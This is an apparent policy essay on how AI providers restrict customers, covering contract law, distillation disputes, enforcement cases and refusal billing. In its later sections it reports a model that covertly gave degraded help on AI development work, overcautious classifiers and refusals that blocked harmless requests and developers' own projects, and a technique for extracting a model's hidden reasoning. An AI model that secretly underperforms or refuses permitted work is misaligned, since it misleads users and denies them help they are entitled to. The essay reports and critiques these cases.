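A provider without a copyright would probably sue for breach of contract under state law. Federal law may preempt, or displace, that claim, because the Copyright Act stops states from creating rights equivalent to copyright that would restrict copying Congress has left free. Courts disagree about whether contracts can create such rights. Some reason that a promise differs from a copyright because it binds only the person who made it. Others will not enforce a promise that merely forbids copying something copyright leaves unprotected. The outcome can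 therefore depend on where the provider sues, and Henderson and Lemley think the recent trend may make such claims harder to win.

They expect little help from two federal statutes that a provider might try instead. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, so it is of limited use to a company whose outputs have no copyright. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is aimed at hacking, but a customer who distils a model may only be asking it questions through a paid account.

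A court might also refuse to enforce a non-compete clause under antitrust law, on grounds of public policy, or under the doctrine of misuse, which stops owners of intellectual property from using it to suppress competition beyond what the right allows. Henderson and Lemley conclude that non-compete clauses would probably be even harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use.

But clauses against harmful use are also legally weak, especially for open-weight models, whose licences normally depend on copyright in the model. Developers of open image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost always forbid sexual images of people who have not consented. Henderson and Lemley found many people making such images but no developer suing them. San Francisco's City Attorney did sue, but as a public official and against the operators of websites that misused the models.

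California has nonetheless passed a law that relies on private licences. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to make licensees preserve a system's ability to attach hidden labels to AI-generated content. A developer who learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If the licence was never enforceable, revoking it may achieve little.

The legal reasoning therefore matters to anyone who wants courts to strike down non-compete clauses but keep the safety clauses. A ruling that providers own nothing they can license would weaken both, while one based on antitrust law or public policy could remove the non-compete clauses and leave the ban on weapons work in place.

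Henderson and Lemley took the absence of lawsuits as a sign that providers know their case is weak. Another possible reason is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts send most disputes with customers to arbitration, which is usually private, so a claim for damages might never become public. OpenAI has considered damages, since its business agreement normally rules out claims for lost profits but removes that protection from a customer who breaks its restrictions, including the non-compete clause.

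### The charge of inconsistency

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on a great deal of writing without its authors' permission, and they now forbid customers to train rival models on their models' output. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in February 2026, many critics called it hypocritical because they saw little difference between distillation and scraping the public internet, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic responded on X that distillation is legitimate when it follows the rules for licensed, open-source technology, but this did not persuade many of them.

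Anthropic's terms for individuals contain a similar imbalance. Unless a user opts out, Anthropic may train its models on that person's conversations with Claude. The user may not train a model on the same conversations, even though Anthropic has assigned the user its rights in the answers. Anthropic does promise businesses that it won't train on their content.

One reply is that customers agreed to the terms, whereas someone who scrapes a public web page has usually not signed anything. This difference matters legally. Providers defend their own training as fair use, which permits some copying of protected works without permission. Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim but not to breach of contract, so a provider can rely on it and still enforce its terms against customers.

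It is less convincing as a moral reply. Many website owners had published terms against scraping, and authors whose books reached the training data through pirate libraries had no chance to refuse. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle the case.

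Providers might also argue that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, while a chatbot doesn't replace the novels it learned from. This argument has some legal support. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used material from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing service. Many novelists would answer that AI-written books do compete with theirs. Either way, the argument is about protecting a market and has nothing to do with safety.

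Another reply is that the campaigns Anthropic opposes involve deception. Anthropic describes them as covert, industrial in scale, and often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. Lying to a supplier is wrong whether or not training on its outputs is. But Anthropic's clause also bars a customer who pays under its own name and is open about its plans, so the deception justifies enforcement against those who lie but doesn't justify the clause itself.

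Only the security reply depends on how dangerous the model is. Training on a frontier model's answers might teach another model to break into a hospital's network, which training on a library of novels would not. If so, a provider can consistently train on the web while refusing to let others train on its model's answers. This argument applies to the most capable models and hardly at all to one that only writes menus.

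Even if a provider is hypocritical about copying, its warnings about danger may still be correct. The charge of inconsistency mainly weakens the providers' commercial complaint that distillers are taking something without paying for it.

### Game cloning and other people's property

Some restrictions protect neither the public from dangerous models nor the provider from rivals. In late October 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found that it had begun refusing to copy video games. Hobbyists had been using AI to reconstruct commercial games' source code and move the games to new machines. A PC version of *Bloodborne* had recently gone viral, and its credits showed that Claude had helped with almost every part.

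A YouTuber published the new instruction for Claude to build original games but not "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under another name. Parreno (2026), in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*, relayed the YouTuber's account that Anthropic had sent the instruction from its own servers around 27 October and that users had no setting to turn it off.

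Parreno linked the instruction to a new safety check that Anthropic had announced in connection with cyberattacks, but Anthropic's stated reason was intellectual property, not safety. Addy Osmani, a member of its technical staff, wrote that the company had added two sentences to Claude Code's instructions "because using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy". GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games* quotes his post, which also said that original games and games built from a user's own designs should keep working.

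Many of those games stopped working. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* collected complaints from developers whom Claude had refused to help with their own projects, and from users who said it blocked harmless reverse engineering. The article also reports that scammers had threatened to turn developers' demos into complete games and release them before the originals were finished, a problem the rule might reduce.

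Anthropic loosened the rule within about a week. When someone asks for a copy of an existing game, Claude now offers to build an original one in the same genre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*.

A restriction can lack a safety purpose without being aimed at competitors. Hobbyists who clone an old racing game endanger nobody and are not training rival models. The rule against such copying protects game studios, and probably Anthropic too, since studios might sue it. Anthropic also promises to defend business customers against some copyright claims over Claude's outputs, though its 2024 terms excluded customers who knew they were infringing.

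The episode is also relevant to the defence of broad rules, because Anthropic wrote a rule that blocked legitimate work and narrowed it within days after complaints. An instruction to a model is easier to change than a contract, and game developers are vocal. But Anthropic's ban on competing products has been undefined since at least May 2024, so the customers it might affect have had to guess what it covers.

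## Who loses access and who keeps it

A provider can enforce a fair rule unfairly, for example by cutting off a small rival while overlooking the same conduct by a large partner. The table compares enforcement decisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google since June 2025. The danger ratings reflect only what the customer was doing with the model, not the argument about racing.

| Date and provider | Customer | Clause used | Reason given | Rival? | Danger of the use | Cost to the provider | Exceptions kept |
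|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, Anthropic | Windsurf, a code editor | None cited | OpenAI's plan to buy it; scarce computing power | About to join one | Low | Lost sales | Users' own API keys |
| August 2025, Anthropic | OpenAI | Non-compete | Staff were using Claude's coding tools | Yes | Low | Small | Benchmarking and safety tests |
| September 2025, Anthropic | Chinese-owned companies | Regional | National security, competition | Some | Low for most, high for a few | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | None announced |
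| December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic | Hackers, scammers and others | Safety | Harmful use | Mostly no | High | Small | None |
| January 2026, Anthropic | xAI staff | Non-compete | None in public | Yes | Low | Small | Cursor's other users |
| January 2026, Anthropic | Subscribers using outside coding tools | Subscription rules | Bugs and unusual traffic | The tools compete with Claude Code | Low | Some subscribers, offset by savings | Paid API |
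| February 2026, Google | Subscribers using OpenClaw, an outside agent | Subscription rules | Overloaded service | Mostly no | Low | Some subscribers, offset by savings | Paid API |
| Reported February 2026, Google | Accounts extracting Gemini's abilities | Ban on extraction | Intellectual property | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown | None known |
| February 2026, Anthropic | US defence department | Safety | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | No | High | A contract worth up to $200 million, and more at risk | Other military and intelligence work |
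| August 2026, OpenAI | Cursor, a code editor | Right to cancel after a change of owner | Distrust of Elon Musk's companies | Owned by one | Low | Lost sales | Users' own API keys; reversed in December |

Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly restricted rivals, or companies that rivals were buying, over uses that posed little danger, which by the reasoning set out earlier is evidence of a competitive motive. But Anthropic also bans dangerous customers who aren't competitors. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations it disrupted in seven areas, including surveillance, scams and biological misuse, and only distillation has much to do with rivals. Most of these customers would probably never have made the news if Anthropic had left them alone. But the report is good publicity and a scammer's account brings in little revenue, so cases involving valuable customers are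 better evidence of its motives.

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* notes that Google's threat intelligence group has disrupted attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. Google attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world but named none of them, so outsiders can't tell how many were rivals.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Windsurf makes a code editor that lets programmers use models from several providers. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all the Claude capacity it bought directly, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf at the time. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and added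 that Anthropic was short of computing power.

After OpenAI's purchase fell through, another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. The likely owner had changed, but Windsurf's users were presumably writing the same kinds of program throughout, so the danger was the same. This is about as clear a case of a competitive motive as the record contains. Safety wasn't a pretext, though, because Anthropic never said that Windsurf was dangerous.

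In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Sources told Wired that OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its models and test safety responses. A spokesperson complained that OpenAI's technical staff were also using Anthropic's coding tools. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and later that month the two companies published safety tests of each other's models.

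A provider that cared about safety would want to keep that exception, but keeping it also requires little of Anthropic, which needs the same access to GPT. The rest of the cutoff is hard to defend as a measure against proliferation, because OpenAI already had its own frontier models.

xAI lost Claude in January 2026. Its staff had been using the model through Cursor, another code editor that offers several providers' models. As VentureBeat relates, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them that Cursor had described the block as a new policy for all of Anthropic's "major competitors". A policy for all major competitors is at least consistent among rivals. It also selects customers by what they sell and not by what they might do with Claude.

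### Cursor after SpaceX bought it

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX then bought Cursor, a large customer of both OpenAI and Anthropic, for $60 billion, making it part of a rival lab. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete, and said the process began with an April partnership with SpaceX to speed up its model training.

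Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not supply its next model, Astra, at all. It said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI mentioned safety only in passing, as one reason it uses custom contracts with large partners.

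Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that his company, by contrast, planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Anthropic cut off one popular editor when a rival lab was about to buy it, but increased its support for another, Cursor, after a rival lab had bought it. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) makes this comparison and suggests that access to SpaceX's computing power is a plausible reason for the difference. Other possible reasons are that Anthropic had more capacity in August 2026 than in June 2025, that Cursor brings it a lot of business, and that it may have seen OpenAI as a more serious competitor than xAI. All of these reasons are commercial. But Anthropic may still block xAI's engineers and serve only Cursor's ordinary customers,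 which would make its conduct more consistent than it looks.

Musk's admission gave OpenAI a stronger reason for distrust than fear of competition alone. IDC says Cursor produces a large, concentrated stream of model outputs from debugging, code review and other programming work, which would be valuable training data for SpaceX's Grok models. It also notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

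But developers could have kept using OpenAI's existing models in Cursor by entering their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. The answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned. IDC's explanation is that OpenAI would then have had a contract with each developer, making misuse easier to trace. The change would also have strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, by making GPT less convenient to use in Cursor.

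Neither company stood to lose much. Cursor put OpenAI's share of its user traffic at about 5%, and it already offered a capable Grok model. Developers had more reason to complain, since they got 75 days' notice under a contract they had never seen. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that European switching rules protect customers who want to leave a cloud provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

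OpenAI eventually kept its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. OpenAI extended the November deadline and on 2 December announced a new agreement that includes Astra, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and OpenAI credited "technical progress" by both teams. This suggests that a narrower measure than a cutoff was possible, although OpenAI may have needed the threat of a cutoff to get it. A start-up with little bargaining power might not have got a new contract.

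### Outside coding tools on Claude subscriptions

A Claude subscription costs a fixed amount, up to $200 a month, and includes Claude Code. Outside tools such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, used to log in with a subscriber's account and pass themselves off to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, said outside tools caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose. He also admitted that Anthropic's filters had banned some accounts by mistake, and said the company was reversing those bans.

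Many developers thought the real reason was money. One, quoted by VentureBeat, estimated that a month of Claude Code use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. Claude Code limits how fast subscribers can use the model, but an agent in an outside tool can run all night. The subscription is priced on the assumption that most people won't do that.

OpenCode's users could still buy Claude through the API, but Anthropic had removed a discount of 80% or more for heavy users on the $200 plan while keeping it in its own competing product. This resembles the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described, in which the rival stays in business with higher costs. OpenAI instead worked with OpenCode to let Codex subscribers use their plans there. That was generous, but OpenAI was also trying to win programmers from Anthropic.

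Anthropic's rules then changed several times. In April it told users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to pay for extra usage on top of their subscriptions. Later that month *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again* (jmsflknr, 2026), a forum thread, cited OpenClaw's documentation as evidence that some of this use was allowed after all. One commenter complained that Anthropic had made no official statement. Another explained that subscribers could run an agent inside Claude Code but could not use the login credentials to build a separate agent. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic counted automated use against separate monthly credit pools from 15 June.

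In February 2026, Google similarly cut off paying subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding tool. Varun Mohan, who works on Antigravity, blamed "malicious usage" that he said had made the service worse for everyone else. Mohan had been Windsurf's chief executive when Anthropic cut off that company's supply of Claude.

A shortage of computing power explains much of this. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) points out that a person might send a chatbot a few hundred prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. Axios says that Anthropic restricted use more aggressively than most because it was the top choice of the programmers who use agents most. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* describes a developer, plainly not a competitor, who lost Claude Code a few days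 after subscribing to the $20 plan.

If a chip shortage was the reason for the limits, they should have loosened once Anthropic had more chips, and some did. Anthropic eased usage caps for most paying subscribers on the day it announced the Colossus deal. But it later introduced separate billing for automated use, so price probably mattered as well as capacity. Its main stated reasons were technical and unrelated to dangerous uses of Claude, so this dispute is weak evidence that providers use safety as a pretext.

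### Revenue that Anthropic gave up

Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later put the figure at "several hundred million dollars". Both figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them.

The rule is only partly an example of enforcement that loses a provider money or favour without weakening a rival. It covers ByteDance and Alibaba, which build models that compete with Claude, so some of the lost revenue came with a competitive advantage. It also covers a Chinese-owned shipping firm that would never have built a model. A provider worried only about rivals could have excluded the AI labs and kept the shipping firm's money. But a lab could buy access through a sister company in another business, so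 even that provider would have some reason to exclude the whole corporate group.

When Anthropic described its new defences in October 2026, it said that it had also forgone "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill usage, by turning distillers away. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports this along with Anthropic's remark that illicit distillers are paying customers and that doing nothing would be easier.

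Those "trillions" of tokens might have been worth tens of millions of dollars, or several times that. Claude Fable 5 launched in June at $10 per million input tokens, so a trillion input tokens would cost $10 million at that price. Output tokens cost more, while cheaper models and discounts bring the average down. Whatever the amount, the refusal was aimed at companies training rival models, so a provider with no interest in safety might have made the same choice.

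### The Pentagon dispute

The US defence department does not sell AI models, so Anthropic gained no advantage over a rival by refusing its terms. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that present models were not reliable enough to control such weapons.

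Neither side gave way, and in late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors as well as its own contract. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case.

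Anthropic had relaxed its rules for government customers before, in ways no student or start-up could have negotiated. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but said it would keep its restrictions on disinformation, censorship, malicious hacking, and the design or use of weapons. A year later it released Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. These models refuse less often when handling classified material. By 2026 Anthropic publicly objected to only two uses, so it had apparently relaxed its restrictions on weapons by then.

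The exceptions weaken any claim that Anthropic applies its safety clauses equally to everyone, but I don't think they weaken the evidence from the refusal itself very much.

 A company that cared only about revenue would have accepted the Pentagon's wording, particularly once it knew the penalty.

Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of the break, so the refusal also won customers. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that, and it was risking far more than app subscriptions.

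OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics objected that it relied heavily on existing law. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic therefore has the strongest record of the three on this point. Its refusal is good evidence that it means its safety clauses, but much weaker evidence of why it enforces its non-compete clause.

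### Glasswing and trusted access

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview version through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

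Google's place on that list counts against the idea that Anthropic only wants to hold rivals back, because Google sells Gemini. But Google also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have similar ties. OpenAI was not among the launch partners.

Starting with such companies makes sense for safety, because fixing a flaw in Windows or Google's Chrome browser protects billions of people, while fixing one in a small firm's booking system protects a few thousand. But the small firm's system stays flawed while the firm waits for the tool that could find the problem. Anthropic partly addressed this objection by including the Linux Foundation and donating money to open-source security groups.

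The case for restricting Mythos also depends on how dangerous it was. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Holding the model back presumably cost Anthropic sales, though computing power was so short that spring that the company might have struggled to serve many customers anyway.

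In June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that pass some requests to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted partners. According to Silicon Canals, the two are the same underlying system. Journalists found that questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines triggered Fable 5's biology classifier. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the word "Hello" alone could trigger it. Anthropic said it was working to reduce these errors, and that approved biology researchers could apply for Mythos 5 through a trusted-access programme.

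A university virologist could get the full model after vetting, while a school biology teacher got a weaker model's answer about cells. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a comparable scheme for security specialists. Such schemes treat people unequally by design, which is reasonable if approval depends on what applicants plan to do and how well they protect their access. It would be harder to defend if a large contract were enough to get approved. Fable 5 also had limits on AI development work, which raise a separate problem because users could not see them at first.

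### Partners that may distil

Some large partners have negotiated much wider rights than ordinary customers have under the non-compete clauses. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft End Exclusivity, Rework Deal With Capped Payments*. The public summary doesn't mention distillation, so the licence's terms on it are unclear.

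In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained a model called Orca on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, which is distillation. They also used text generated by GPT-3.5 to train the first of Microsoft's small Phi models, and Microsoft published Phi parameters for anyone to download. These models were weak by today's standards and posed little danger, but an outside start-up that had done the same thing would have risked breaking OpenAI's terms.

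Apple appears to have an explicit right to distil Gemini. It agreed in January 2026 to base its next generation of models on Gemini, and The Information reported in March that Apple could distil Gemini into smaller models that run on Apple devices. Neither company has published the contract.

These deals show that OpenAI and Google do not consider distillation too dangerous to permit. The deals are consistent with a safety motive if the contracts require safeguards, and Apple has a reputation to protect and can be held to its promises. They are equally consistent with selling a valuable right to whoever can afford it. The contract terms would help show which explanation is right. Google's public terms for the Gemini API give a small company with excellent safeguards no way to earn the same permission.

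### The burden on ordinary developers

Anthropic's newest defences against distillation also affect customers who are not distilling. One of them protects Claude's reasoning trace. When a program calls Claude through the API, Anthropic returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The program sends this block back with its next request, along with the earlier conversation, so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Copiers found that they could get Claude to decrypt the block and print the reasoning by rewriting the earlier conversation.

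The API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a thinking block have changed since Claude produced it. This also affects honest developers, whose programs may shorten a long exchange to save money, add a reminder halfway through or give Claude a new tool. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* offers replacements for these techniques, but adopting them takes work. Developers can instead let the API discard the affected blocks, though Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens, and therefore the bill.

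At first the check applied only to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic said it began with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of abuse there. On Claude Opus 5.5, for example, a start-up founded in September has to adapt its software, while a competitor with an older account doesn't. The check depends on the account's age regardless of the company's size, so a bank that opens a new account faces it too, but established companies are more likely to have old accounts. On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applies the check to everyone, which removes most of the unfairness and spreads the burden more widely.

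Users of Claude Code don't have to change anything, because Anthropic's own products handle thinking blocks for them. Makers of competing tools have to write that handling themselves. This isn't necessarily deliberate, since any company can update its own software to fit its own rules, but it adds to the disadvantage that the subscription rules already created.

Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September 2026. Its *Refusals and fallback* lists three categories in which a customer pays even if Claude produces no answer: biology, attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and help with developing competing AI models. Blocked requests about hacking are free. Anthropic says that the charges deter people who keep probing its safeguards, and that it charges only where its classifiers rarely make mistakes. 许 gives the threshold as a false-positive rate below 0.1%, meaning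 the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests.

Wrongful refusals cost most customers very little. Suppose a company sends a million harmless requests a month, each with 20,000 input tokens at $10 per million tokens, for an input bill of $200,000. If the classifiers wrongly block one request in a thousand, the company pays $200 for the 1,000 refusals, plus the cost of sending those requests to another model. But a two-person team that works on vaccines or trains small language models may send mostly requests that resemble forbidden ones, so it could pay for refusals at a much higher rate than the average customer.

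The choice of categories fits Anthropic's explanation reasonably well. Anthropic would have less reason to charge for biology if it mainly wanted to punish rivals, and it would have charged for hacking too if it wanted to punish the most dangerous requests. However, only Anthropic measures the error rates, so customers have to trust its figures.

Google may also be charging for refusals. In a forum post titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a developer complained that the model bills users for a refusal and for a hidden safety instruction added to their prompt, whereas blocked requests cost nothing on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. According to the developer, the response does not disclose this. Anthropic at least names the category and reports the tokens.

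### Innocent reasons for unequal treatment

Vetting a customer costs about the same whether the customer is large or small. Suppose that checking an applicant's identity, staff and security takes $5,000 of employees' time. A provider can easily justify that for a customer who spends $1 million a year, but not for one who spends $240. So it will offer the large customer a tailored agreement and apply an automatic rule to the small one, even if it considers them equally trustworthy.

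Large customers are also easier to hold to a promise. They have lawyers, assets a court can reach and a name they can't quickly replace, whereas a distiller using false identities can open another account in minutes. OpenAI's stated preference for custom contracts with large partners therefore makes sense. It also means that a large customer suspected of breaking the rules is more likely than a small one to get a negotiation, as SpaceX did, instead of an automatic ban.

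Sometimes the government, rather than the provider, decides who loses access. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, a US export control order suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, including for Anthropic's foreign employees, as Tech Jacks Solutions reported. Customers abroad lost the models regardless of their size or how they used them.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check how much of the difference they account for. No provider is known to publish enforcement figures by customer size or by whether the customer is a competitor. Anthropic's total of banned accounts combines all kinds of customers, and its threat reports cover cases it selected. Useful figures would compare customers flagged for the same conduct, showing how many in each size group were warned, suspended or banned, and how quickly. They would also have to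 account for how many people use each account. Providers could give these figures to an auditor without naming any customer.

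## Claude Fable 5's limits on AI development work

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable language models. The model would give less effective help with such work without telling the user. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (a model's first and longest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave both a safety reason and a non-compete reason for the restriction in the same passage.

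*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The original listed three kinds of method: changing the user's prompt, adding "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and retraining a small part of the model.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share of those organisations' own traffic could be much higher. If they used Claude as much as the average customer, Anthropic would be weakening at least 30% of the answers they received. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be closer to 3%.

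### The argument about speeding up other developers

The safety argument comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which warns that the company's work may help other developers build powerful systems sooner. They can distil Anthropic's models, learn from leaks or from studying how Claude behaves, and benefit from the investment and chip production that Anthropic's commercial success encourages. Even if Anthropic keeps its own models safe, these developers may build equally risky ones "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

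In June Anthropic added a more direct measure, a technical limit on using Fable 5 for AI development. Recent models can speed up their own development, so a rival that buys access to Fable 5 can use it to build its own next model. The non-compete clause already forbade this, but Anthropic can't easily enforce it, so scrupulous labs would go without Fable 5's help while unscrupulous ones used it. Anthropic wanted a technical limit to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

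In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, made the training of a small language model about 70 times faster on average. Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of human work. But the company found that AI assistance fell well short of doubling the overall pace of its own progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement.

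The case for restrictions may still hold, because a lab that is behind can follow methods that others have already shown to work, and so may need engineering more than research judgement. The same model could then speed up that lab more than it speeds up Anthropic. This is conjecture, and Anthropic offered no measurement of it.

It is also unclear whether faster development is more dangerous. Anthropic conceded in the Risk Report that it might raise or lower risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time to improve safety measures, pass laws, and study models before they become very dangerous. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian countries, and advanced AI may arrive while chips are still fairly scarce and developers still use training methods that Anthropic thinks are less likely to produce dangerous goals.

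Concern for democracies' lead in AI would justify limiting Chinese labs but not an American university, while concern about the overall pace of AI development would justify limiting everyone, including Anthropic.

### Objections to the hidden limit

The restriction caused an outcry within hours, mainly because of how Anthropic enforced it. When Fable 5's classifiers caught a request about biology, hacking or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. For AI development requests, Fable 5 gave worse answers without notifying the user. A researcher whose training run failed could not tell whether Claude had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened its advice. A forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, pointed out that Anthropic's launch announcement had not mentioned this category.

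A developer who sees a refusal may lose a few minutes, since they can take the question to another model, but one who doesn't know the help is limited could spend weeks working from bad advice. Hiding the limit therefore made it more effective against any rival, dangerous or not, and made Anthropic's mistakes more harmful to the people it wrongly flagged.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic was within its rights and found its visible filters frustrating but intellectually consistent. He objected most to the inconsistency of not giving AI research requests the same visible downgrade, which made him see the restrictions as a mix of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". He also argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is itself misaligned, meaning that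 it doesn't act as people intend.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, worried about the credibility of AI safety in general. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him as saying that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety is hype "to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". This objection holds even if Anthropic was sincere, because people who think one safety measure was a cover for something else will be slower to trust the next one.

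Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, thought the policy increased the danger. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, so the frontier would still advance and power would become less evenly spread. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he proposed the opposite rule: the lab with the top model should not use it for frontier work, but everyone else should have access. Howard said the frontier would then stand still "by definition", but that is wrong because another lab could use the top model to build a better one. His complaint about unequal power doesn't depend on his proposal, however.

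Willison thought the justification sounded like science fiction, and he disliked the idea of a model silently corrupting its answers to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. After the reversal, he went further than Lambert and said Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic's measurements suggest that some acceleration had occurred by June, though far less than the runaway self-improvement of science fiction.

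Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Most such work doesn't involve pretraining a frontier model or designing chips, so his concern depends largely on how often the filter flags it by mistake.

According to Goldman, the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, partly defended the company in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to want others to develop frontier models with Fable or Mythos, even if those reasons were partly competitive, but he called the hidden enforcement a serious mistake. His defence is stronger than one that relies on Anthropic's good intentions, because it would still hold if the company were shown to be mostly protecting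 its lead.

### The reversal

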